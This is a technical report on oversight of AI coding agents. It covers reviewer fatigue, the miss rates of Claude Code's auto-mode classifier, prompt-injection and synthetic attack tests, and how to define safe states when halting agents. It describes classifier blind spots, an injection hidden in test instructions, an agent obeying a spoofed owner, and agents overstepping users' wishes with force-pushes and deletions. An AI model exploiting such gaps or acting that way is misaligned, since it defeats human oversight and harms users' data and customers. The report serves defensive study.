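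A popular remedy is to ask people less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. This reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions when sent every action, and 42% when sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan notes that the advantage of asking less follows from the assumed fatigue curve and calls for a study to measure the curve in real people. Anthropic's testers started below the 20% floor. If real reviewers are like them, asking less often would help much less than in the simulation, because there is little attention to preserve.

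### Were the testers unusually careless?

The testers may have been less careful than they would have been with their own projects. They would have lost nothing if a directory had been deleted, and someone who thinks an environment is disposable can reasonably approve almost anything in it. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and it published the results in a product announcement without the list of commands or the testers' instructions.

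Independent evidence supports the direction of the result, though not the exact figure. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear more such stories and click through more prompts, although the gap remained after an adjustment for how much they used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general.

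In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied records of 11,429 reviews in which 400 people assessed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments.

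The laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) avoids that ambiguity because the researchers planted the errors. In it, 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The defective code passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's stated confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether they have checked the work.

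The 39% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. The programmers were reviewing finished work, and on the tasks where they found the defect they spent nearly 11 minutes on average, which is longer than most people spend on a permission prompt.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. It handles a tool call in this order:

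1. The user's own permission rules still come first, but auto mode sets aside permissions so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review.
3. A separate model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude can try another route, as after any rejection.

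The classifier sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It does not see the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that withholding the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and withholding the results prevents malicious text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly.

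This protection can also keep the classifier from catching mistakes. Suppose the agent in the account-closing job refunds $315 to customer 23, whose balance is $31.50. The classifier would see the employee's request and the refund call, but not the database result with the true balance, so it would have nothing to compare the amount with. Developers can supply such facts separately if they anticipate that the classifier will need them.

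By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, sending sensitive data to outsiders, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the dangerous detail. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite a project's shared history) must name the branch. The user can also add a block with an instruction such as "don't push", though Anthropic warns that, like any other instruction, it can lose its effect in a long session.

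After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again. The sessions with the most suspicious behaviour therefore go to a human reviewer, and humans did far worse in Anthropic's study. A person who sees a prompt after an hour without any may pay more attention than one who has just answered 50, but the study didn't test this.

### Auto mode's miss rate depends on the kind of danger

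The original classifier works in two passes. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about the actions the first flags. The second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

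In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. As in the account-closing job, the question is how much a vague plan authorises, and a model can get this wrong much as an employee can.

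Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found further gaps by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

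Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, got a far worse result in April, before that strengthening. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. These requests led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the ones that overstepped. One reason was that 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that overstepped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

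| Dangerous actions | Auto mode's miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after strengthening | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real cases of going beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions that the classifier judged | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81% |

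Auto mode does well when a command is plainly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. This pattern is plausible, although the rows come from different versions of the classifier. Only the third row has human results, and its commands were "clearly dangerous", which favors the classifier. On ambiguous requests, people might do better than auto mode or just as badly.

A command doesn't always show whether it will do harm. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, a standard command for deleting temporary files. A file in the project determines what it actually deletes, and in one of their cases it deletes the source code. They built 102 tasks with harm hidden this way, and 71.6% ended in harm without any approval step. With auto mode's design, 62.7% did. When they replaced the classifier with a reviewer that first ran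 each command in an isolated copy and looked at the effects, 6.9% did. They used another company's model as the classifier, so the results apply to auto mode's design, not to the reviewer that Anthropic runs.

People who see only the command face the same limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents with coding agents, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched the prompts off or let everything through. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge.

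### Production sessions and hidden instructions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval or auto mode. It had a model grade sessions for harm, using only those that its safety systems had already flagged and that came from accounts that allow such use of their data. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

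Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. People may choose manual approval because their work is risky, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. If they flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions (invented numbers), flagged sessions with serious harm would come to 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look worse. Without the real flagging rates, the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

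Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, also need careful interpretation. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves resisted nearly every attack and left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, asked for more independent confirmation. He described an attack in which the instructions for running a project's tests call for a harmless-sounding package that steals data, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it.

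### Rejecting a plan and catching a mistake

The rejection rates given earlier, 39% for plans and 3% for single permission requests, can't establish that people read plans properly and approve single requests without checking them, though that may be true. A user who wants a plan changed chooses "No, keep planning" and explains what to change, so many of the 39% are probably ordinary revisions. Permission requests mostly concern routine commands, and if only 3% of them deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would refuse 3%. The tester study avoided this problem by including a planted command that everyone should have refused. Anthropic reports no such test for plans.

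Still, the plan is worth reviewing carefully, because it gives the employee in the account-closing job a chance to question whether these customers should lose their accounts at all, and whether the deletion should wait a month in case somebody complains. Later prompts about single refunds don't cover either question. But the plan lacks the amounts, so the employee also needs the itemised list suggested earlier, ideally next to the balances in the database.

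The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues offers some support for using concrete material of this kind. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, less often approved destructive commands and three other risky types of action without close review. This may be because careful people both inspect diffs and review risky actions closely, but it also seems likely that a list of changes helps by giving people something definite to check.

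### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than too many prompts. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Agents need supervision while they run. Developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions beforehand, and a check of the output afterwards misses errors.
2. Current systems demand more of the supervisor than people can give. One person has to pursue a goal of their own, follow a fast stream of calls and judge each request as an expert. Under that load people fall back on shortcuts. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.
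3. Long use of automation weakens the skills that supervision requires. Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more the system does, the less practice its operator has when it fails.
4. Developers may train agents on the approvals of these weakened supervisors. The agents would then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

They conclude that oversight, as developers and companies now arrange it, "degrades the overseer".

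The second premise has the best support, including most of the evidence above. The third is harder to assess. A decline from 17% to 5% within one session looks like fatigue or habit, which a break might cure, rather than lost skill, which would take much longer to rebuild. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill matters for oversight, with self-described beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%. But they found no link between experience with AI agents and success. If heavy use of agents quickly reduced the ability to supervise them, experienced users should have done worse, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect. On the fourth premise, Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and report no measured case.

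The first premise shows that something must supervise the agent as it runs, but not that the supervisor must be a person. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should completely replace mandatory human review of code. An automated reviewer doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's study it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as human reviewers did. Mitchell and colleagues address a related objection, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also reject the hope that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions.

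Evidence from code review gives some reason for caution about fully replacing human reviewers with automated ones. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found that projects accepted 68% of proposed code changes that only humans had reviewed and 45% of those that only automated agents had reviewed. Much of the automated feedback was noise. However, acceptance does not measure safety, and projects may leave the changes they care least about to the automated reviewers.

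The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Even Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating checks that require no judgement and asking people fewer, better-chosen questions. The camps disagree about how well people will handle the decisions that remain. Auto mode leaves them with a few hard cases and little routine practice. The third premise implies that they will handle those cases badly, while the fatigue explanation implies that they will handle them better than before. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous prompt in sessions where auto mode had handled everything else.

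### Experiments on the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents.

| Remedy | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or state what assumption an approval rests on |
| Better-chosen decisions | Clear limits on what the agent may do alone, related actions grouped for one review |
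| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors, checks on whether review time rises with complexity |
| Training | Regular practice at the underlying task without AI |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation, shifts |
| Roles | Reviewers who have the right expertise and gain nothing from approving |

They expect these to work only in combination, and they warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

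*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, some did both and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both did not appear to help further and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that asked its staff to choose between the two questions would probably pick the wrong one. The result also suggests that adding more remedies may not help when they all compete for the same person's attention.

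Other forms of friction have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. It also cites five studies, with a combined 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. For the account-closing job, this suggests showing the date of each customer's last order beside the record due for deletion, so the employee doesn't have to look up 40 customers.

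Planted errors are the remedy closest to Anthropic's own method. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an organisation could respond to a missed error with a break, a rotation or retraining. At a detection rate of 13.6%, almost every reviewer would be due for one of these immediately. A visible failure may also make people more careful afterwards. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only 12 people contributed to the first figure and 6 to the second, so the true difference could be much smaller.

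If alertness fades that quickly, a company would have to plant errors almost constantly to keep its reviewers careful. It would need far fewer to measure how often they catch errors. With thirty planted errors, each set up so that approving it has no effect, the company could estimate $d$ to within about 18 percentage points, which is enough to tell a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 14%.

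## What a safe state is when the effects are in software

Reviewers miss many dangerous actions, so somebody will sometimes have to stop an agent in the middle of a job. Suppose that, in the invented example, this happens after the 17th refund and before the 17th email. The company then needs to know whether it can leave everything as it is until the next morning. Engineers who work on chemical plants and cars call a condition that can be left this way a "safe state", and the EU's AI Act uses the same term. The term is harder to apply to refunds and databases, because software rarely has an equivalent of a closed valve or a parked car.

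### Safe states in plants and vehicles

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe. A draft of its definitions (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 1997) defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where the EUC is the equipment under control, such as a boiler, and safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk". Because the standard treats the control system as separate from the equipment, a safe state is a condition of the boiler, and switching off the computer that runs the boiler may or may not bring about that state.

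This definition is nearly circular, so engineers make it specific by tying it to particular dangers. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, quotes the 2010 edition, in which a safety function achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Lundteigen (2026), in the university text *Functional Safety*, explains that under IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, engineers must specify the safe state for each safety function, the time allowed for reaching it, and the requirements for resetting the function after a shutdown. They must also identify states that are safe individually but create a hazard when they occur together. One of her sample requirements is that a high-pressure shutdown must happen within 500 milliseconds.

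ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, defines a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk", according to CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025). That mode can be driving on slowly, so the vehicle doesn't have to stop to be in a safe state under this definition.

Automated driving uses a narrower term, "minimal risk condition", which SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3 of SAE's scale, a person must be ready to take over and bring the vehicle to this condition, while at Levels 4 and 5 the driving system must be able to do it alone. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car has a failure in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

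A vehicle's safe state depends on where it stops as well as whether it stops. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous and says it basically means where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. Under proposed United Nations guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but how it gets there can vary. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which may drive to the hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor), which might halt immediately.

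BSI's two vehicles differ in how well the controller can still steer. For an agent, it similarly matters whether it can still be relied on to finish its work. If the company stops the agent because the office is closing, the agent can email customer 17 first. If the company stops it because the refunds look wrong, the agent shouldn't send anything else, and a person or a simple program has to finish with customer 17.

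The engineering definitions work because machines tend to have resting positions. A spring can hold a valve shut and a brake can hold a car in place, with no computer involved, and a sensor can confirm the result. But an agent's effects are spread across databases, payment companies and inboxes, and some of these keep changing after the agent stops.

### What keeps running after a halt

A real account-closing job would probably need some housekeeping that the simple version left out. Suppose the agent locked the 40 accounts before the first refund so nobody could change a balance while it worked. It scheduled a job to switch off all 40 logins at 18:00. It also started a sub-agent, a second agent working under its direction, to find customers whose processing had failed and process them again. Both agents use the same payment-system key, which stays valid until midnight.

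The main agent halts at 16:00, and the employee who runs the job has gone home until 09:00. At 16:10 the sub-agent finds that customer 17 has had no email, treats this as a failure, and starts again from the refund, so customer 17 receives the money twice. At 18:00 the scheduled job shuts out all 40 customers, including 23 who have received neither their money nor a message, even though every program has worked as designed.

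Several researchers have pointed to such leftovers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which concerns large groups of interacting agents, recommends reliably tracking every sub-process an agent may have started or delegated. Zhu and Cai classify agents partly by whether their credentials and obligations survive an interruption.

Even pausing an agent may not stop all its effects. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined agents that request several calls at once, one of which needs a person's decision. In five frameworks (toolkits for building agents), the other calls could take effect although the run had paused or the person had said no. The frameworks work in four different ways and run on two language platforms, so a single programming mistake can't be the cause. When a gate outside the framework controlled every effect, the other calls waited too, and nothing took effect if the person said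 no.

### Four candidate definitions

The simplest definition of a safe state is that the agent has halted, meaning it has stopped issuing tool calls. This definition covers the controller but not the equipment, which here means the accounts, the payment system and the inboxes. At 16:00 the agent has halted, but two harmful events are already set to happen. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, describes a real agent that also met this definition when it shut itself down on the orders of a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. It also deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on his orders.

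Halting is enough if it comes before the agent has changed anything. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of vehicles and has a "safe-halt path". If a check fails, the system takes no action on the vehicle, gives a short explanation and passes the problem to a person. The checks run before the command does, so the halt leaves no half-finished command. (Some formal models assume this outcome everywhere. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), halting leads to a safe state from any state that isn't already unsafe.)

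A stricter definition requires the company to restore the state from before the agent began. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing that state, counts files, running processes and external services as part of it. The company can't recall the 16 emails from its customers' inboxes. It could perhaps take back the 17 refunds, but 16 of those customers have emails about the money, and reversing the payments would probably upset them more than leaving the refunds in place.

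The restoration test therefore rejects some harmless states, and it can also accept harmful ones. If an agent halts halfway through closing a security hole, restoring the earlier state reopens the hole. If a colleague has corrected a customer's address in the meantime, restoring the old record erases the correction. So restoration can't be the definition of a safe state, though it is often a good way to reach one.

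Alternatively, the company could call a state safe if no harm will follow without further action by an agent. Harm is the right criterion, and this definition correctly classes the situation at 16:00 as unsafe, as long as "agent" includes the sub-agent. But it has no time limit, and given long enough, almost any unfinished job does some harm. Customer 17 will notice an unexplained payment on a bank statement, and sooner or later one of the locked customers will want to order something. Taken literally, the definition would class nearly every interruption as unsafe. It also doesn't make anyone responsible for unlocking the accounts.

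The remaining definition adds a holding time, a stated period during which no unacceptable harm will follow even if nobody acts. It also requires a record of every open effect (one that still needs attention, such as the lock) and a person responsible for each. For the account-closing job, the company might choose a holding time of 17 hours, from 16:00 to 09:00. The situation at 16:00 fails this test because of the events at 16:10 and 18:00. If the harness disables the payment key and cancels the scheduled job when it stops the agent, the situation may pass, even though the account-closing job is unfinished. This definition requires more bookkeeping than the others, but it is the only one that gives sensible answers here.

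### A condition the company can check

To use this definition, the company needs a more exact version. The one below is a synthesis and does not come from any single standard or paper. A system is in a safe state for holding time $T$ if it meets four conditions:

1. The data satisfy rules that the company wrote down before the job began, such as "no customer has more than one refund", and any exception is on a list of open effects.
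2. The list also contains everything that is still pending, including queued jobs, running processes, locks and requests with an unknown outcome.
3. No agent or sub-agent holds a live credential (a password or digital key) with which it could cause a new effect, apart from any narrow permission that keeps the system safe.
4. Every open effect $i$ has a named owner and satisfies

$$T + r_i \le h_i.$$

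Here $h_i$ is the time from the halt until the effect would cause unacceptable harm if nobody acted, and $r_i$ is the time its owner would need to deal with it. The inequality means that everyone can ignore the system for time $T$ and the owners can still deal with each effect before it causes unacceptable harm. The longest possible holding time is therefore the smallest value of $h_i - r_i$.

With invented times, the situation at 16:00 looks like this:

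| Open effect | $h_i$ | $r_i$ | $h_i - r_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sub-agent is about to repeat the 17th refund | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | −5 minutes |
| The scheduled job will switch off 40 logins | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| The 40 accounts are locked | 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours |
| Customer 17 has no explanation for the refund | 72 hours | 15 minutes | 71 hours 45 minutes |

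The negative number means that an employee could not prevent the second refund even by starting work at exactly 16:00, so software has to prevent it. If the harness disables both agents' credentials and cancels the scheduled job as part of the halt, the first two rows no longer apply. The state is then safe for 23 hours, which is more than the 17 the company needs.

The harness has to take these steps in the right order. If only the credential that placed the lock can release it, disabling that credential leaves the lock in place until someone finds an administrator, and $r_i$ grows from one hour to however long that takes. Disabling a credential and locking an account are both sensible precautions, but together they can create the kind of combined hazard IEC 61511 requires engineers to look for.

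Most parts of the condition have a source. The focus on the equipment and on unacceptable risk comes from IEC, and the comparison of times resembles the response times in Lundteigen's list. The treatment of pending effects draws on *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests. In its interruption scenario, a safe agent stops changing things, holds or cancels queued work, saves a checkpoint, reports its status and waits for explicit confirmation before resuming. The condition on credentials follows from *The Law of Stop*, which argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. For the same reason, the harness, not the agent, should disable the key.

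The idea of an owner comes from two sources. In Nowaczyk's work, a halted agent hands its problem to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the environment responsible for halting an agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects. This report adds the holding time and the inequality.

Software can check much of this by querying the database, the job queue and the list of active credentials. It should not rely on the agent's own report, because an agent that lost its connection during the 17th refund may have no record of whether the refund went through. People estimate the values of $h_i$, and the company decides what counts as unacceptable. IEC's draft defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so it gives little guidance on a frozen account or a lost $31.50.

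It is easy to underestimate $r_i$. Where a human action is part of a plant's safety system, the IEC (2003) standard for process plants requires engineers to specify how available and reliable the operator is and to include this in their calculations. An $r_i$ of 15 minutes is too short for an owner who is on holiday. If one person owns several open effects, the time for each has to include the wait while that person handles the others.

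The list of open effects is useful again at 09:00, when the employee wants to restart the job. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends pairing every means of interruption with a procedure for resuming safely. Without the list, a restarted agent could repeat the sub-agent's mistake and begin customer 17 from the refund. The agent should also check whether any customers have been in touch overnight, since the approved plan assumed that the accounts were dormant.

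### Four harder cases

Suppose an agent has sent a confidential document to the wrong person. Whether a safe state exists depends on what the document contains. If it contains a password, the company can make the document harmless by changing the password. If it contains medical records, the company can't make the recipient forget them. Harm could follow at any moment, so $h_i$ is effectively zero and no holding time satisfies the inequality.

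The company should still disable the link, ask the recipient to delete the file and warn the patients. The result is better described as what vehicle engineers call a minimal risk condition than as a safe state, because the company cannot control further harm from the leak. Past damage alone would not rule out a safe state, just as a car with a dented door can be safely parked.

A **database migration** moves data from one structure to another. If the agent halts after copying 60% of the records, while all new orders still go to the old database, the partial copy does no harm and the company can probably leave it for weeks. If new orders are already split between the old and new databases, the two differ more with every order, and $h_i$ may be only minutes. The company could then make both read-only, so that customers can look at their orders but not place new ones. This costs sales, but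 it gives the engineers time to repair the data.

IEC notes that equipment may pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one. A careful engineer plans a data migration the same way, by copying the data, comparing the copies, switching over and only later deleting the original. An agent running the migration can stop between any two stages without leaving the data inconsistent.

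A trading agent buys $1 million of shares and halts before making a second trade that would have offset the risk. The records are correct, the agent has no live credentials and a trader is responsible for the position, but the price keeps moving. Since nobody knows when an unacceptable loss will occur, the condition must use a probability instead of a fixed $h_i$.

Suppose the share price has a standard deviation of 2% over a trading day of six and a half hours, and its movements are normally distributed. The chance of being more than $10,000 down is then about 0.5% after 15 minutes and 10% after an hour. A company that accepts a 1% chance of such a loss can hold the shares for about 18 minutes, including the time the trader needs to sell them. A holding time of 17 hours is far too long.

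This case also shows why the condition requires a list of pending effects rather than an empty queue. A standing order to sell if the price falls below a certain level is a pending effect, and it limits the loss. An agent that cancelled all its queued work when interrupted, including this order, would make the position more dangerous.

**A service that fails if the agent stops.** Some agents keep a service running, for example by adding servers when traffic rises. IEC notes in its definition of a safe state that some safe states exist only while something continuously controls the equipment. Fowler distinguishes control systems, which keep equipment safe while it goes on working, from protection systems, which make it safer even if that interrupts the work. Halting the agent is a form of protection, but a service that depends on the agent needs continuous control.

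The company therefore has to replace the agent as soon as it stops the agent. In one of SAE's examples, a car with a failed computing module switches to a redundant one to reach a minimal risk condition. The agent's replacement could be much simpler than the agent, such as a program that keeps a generous fixed number of servers running. The holding time is then how long that many servers are likely to be enough.

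A watchdog could make the switch. In a process plant, a watchdog is a device that working software has to reset regularly. If the resets stop, it can cut power to a group of outputs and put the process into a safe state. In the server example, a missed reset would start the fixed program, which needs its own live credential. The exception in the third condition allows this.

### The last point of safe return

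One objection is that some tasks have no safe state once they have begun. An agent that publishes a company's financial results too early cannot make them secret again. An agent defending a network against an attack may cause harm whether it continues or stops. If so, a company gains little by defining a safe state for the time between approvals, because the agent could not reach it.

For the financial results, the company can move the approval gate. The gate should come before the last point of safe return, which is the latest point in a task from which somebody could still reach a safe state with the time and means available. To find this point, the company can go through the plan and ask after each step whether it could still satisfy the condition if the agent stopped there, even if the step had gone wrong.

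In the account-closing job, the company can keep or delete the backup. If it refunds the wrong amount, it can pay the difference or try to recover the excess. But if an email shows one customer's name and balance to another, the company can't undo the disclosure. So the last point of safe return is just before the first email, and the employee should see all 40 emails then. If nobody has tested the backup, the deletion needs a gate as well.

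An agent halts at an approval gate until somebody answers, so the state it halts in has to be safe for at least as long as the reviewer may take. If the agent asks for approval at 17:00 with 40 accounts locked and the reviewer answers two days later, the wait itself has caused harm. SAE describes a Level 3 car that asks its user to take over after a radar failure and meanwhile keeps driving at a lower speed for several seconds. An agent can't assume that its reviewer will respond that quickly. It should release its locks before it asks, or the harness should release them after a set time and treat silence as a refusal.

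Requiring approval earlier has drawbacks. The reviewer decides before the agent has encountered anything unexpected in the job, and may miss the error, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The company can also be wrong about the last point from which the agent can return to a safe state, since this depends on facts such as whether a backup works. Zhu and Cai observe that much of the evidence on recovery comes from settings that researchers can reset, so it provides little information about recovery from effects on real customers.

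For the agent defending a network, the problem remains wherever the approval gate is placed. The situation was unsafe before the agent started, so waiting for approval is harmful too. The company has to compare the harm from acting with the harm from waiting, preferably before any attack, and decide which actions the agent may take without asking. Disconnecting an infected laptop is a good candidate because somebody can reconnect it the next day, but wiping the laptop is not.

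## Holding back, undoing and compensating for an agent's effects

In the account-closing job, the last point of safe return comes just before the first email, but the company can move it later by holding the emails in a queue. The job can then run much further before anything becomes final, and the employee can read the actual messages instead of a plan to write them. Database engineers used this technique, and two others for effects that have already happened, long before AI agents existed.

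### Three techniques from databases

A bank transfer takes money out of one account and adds it to another. A crash between the two steps would make the money vanish, so databases group such steps into a transaction, whose changes either all take effect or all disappear. The changes stay provisional until the program either commits the transaction, which makes them permanent, or aborts it, which discards them. A harness can treat an agent's effects the same way. A staged effect is one that the agent has prepared but the harness holds back until commit.

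A snapshot is a copy of the state from before the agent began work. Restoring it undoes the agent's effects, as long as they are in files or databases that the company controls. It also erases any changes anyone else has made since the snapshot.

Neither technique suits a job that runs for hours or involves several companies. A transaction that long would keep other work waiting, and a travel agent can't restore an airline's database. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for such jobs. It splits the job into small transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which commits immediately, and pairs every $T_i$ with a compensating transaction $C_i$. If $T_j$ fails, the system runs

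$$C_{j-1}, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

Suppose a booking system reserves a flight and a hotel, then fails to book a car. It cancels the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The traveller may still owe a cancellation fee, so compensation leads to an acceptable state that can differ from the original.

### Checking a whole task before releasing anything

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply staging to everything an agent does in one task. Their example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. The message may reveal the secret, although each step looks harmless on its own. Their system, Cordon, sits between the agent and its tools:

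1. It records every result that a tool returns, and which later results, file changes and messages draw on it. A summary of a secret log still counts as derived from a secret, even if the key no longer appears in it.
2. It holds back the effects. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read but nobody else sees. Messages and network requests go into an outbox, together with their destination and a code that prevents double sending.
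3. Before releasing anything, it checks all of this together against a set of rules. For example, nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorised destination, and untrusted material may not justify a change to a sensitive file.
4. If an effect needs a person's approval, it stays in the outbox until the person answers. The approval covers one action on one object, to one destination, within a set time. After a refusal or a timeout, Cordon discards the changes in the shadow copy.
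5. Once the checks and approvals are complete, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages. If it crashes while doing so, it does not resend a message that may already have gone, unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. Without protection, the harm occurred in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon did not lower the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, which was 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and 100% both with and without it on another.

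The perfect score is less impressive because the same team designed the workflows around harms that emerge across several steps, which are what Cordon tracks. A refund of $315 instead of $31.50 would break none of the rules above. Cordon also sometimes requests approval instead of blocking an effect. A fixed policy that approved every request gave 45 approvals in the 45 workflows. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would release most of the harmful effects that Cordon referred to them.

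Those approvals raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Excluding the wait for approval, Cordon was about a quarter faster than the unprotected agent, partly because it stopped harmful runs early. The approvals must therefore have taken around 12 seconds per task, and they would take longer if the approver were away.

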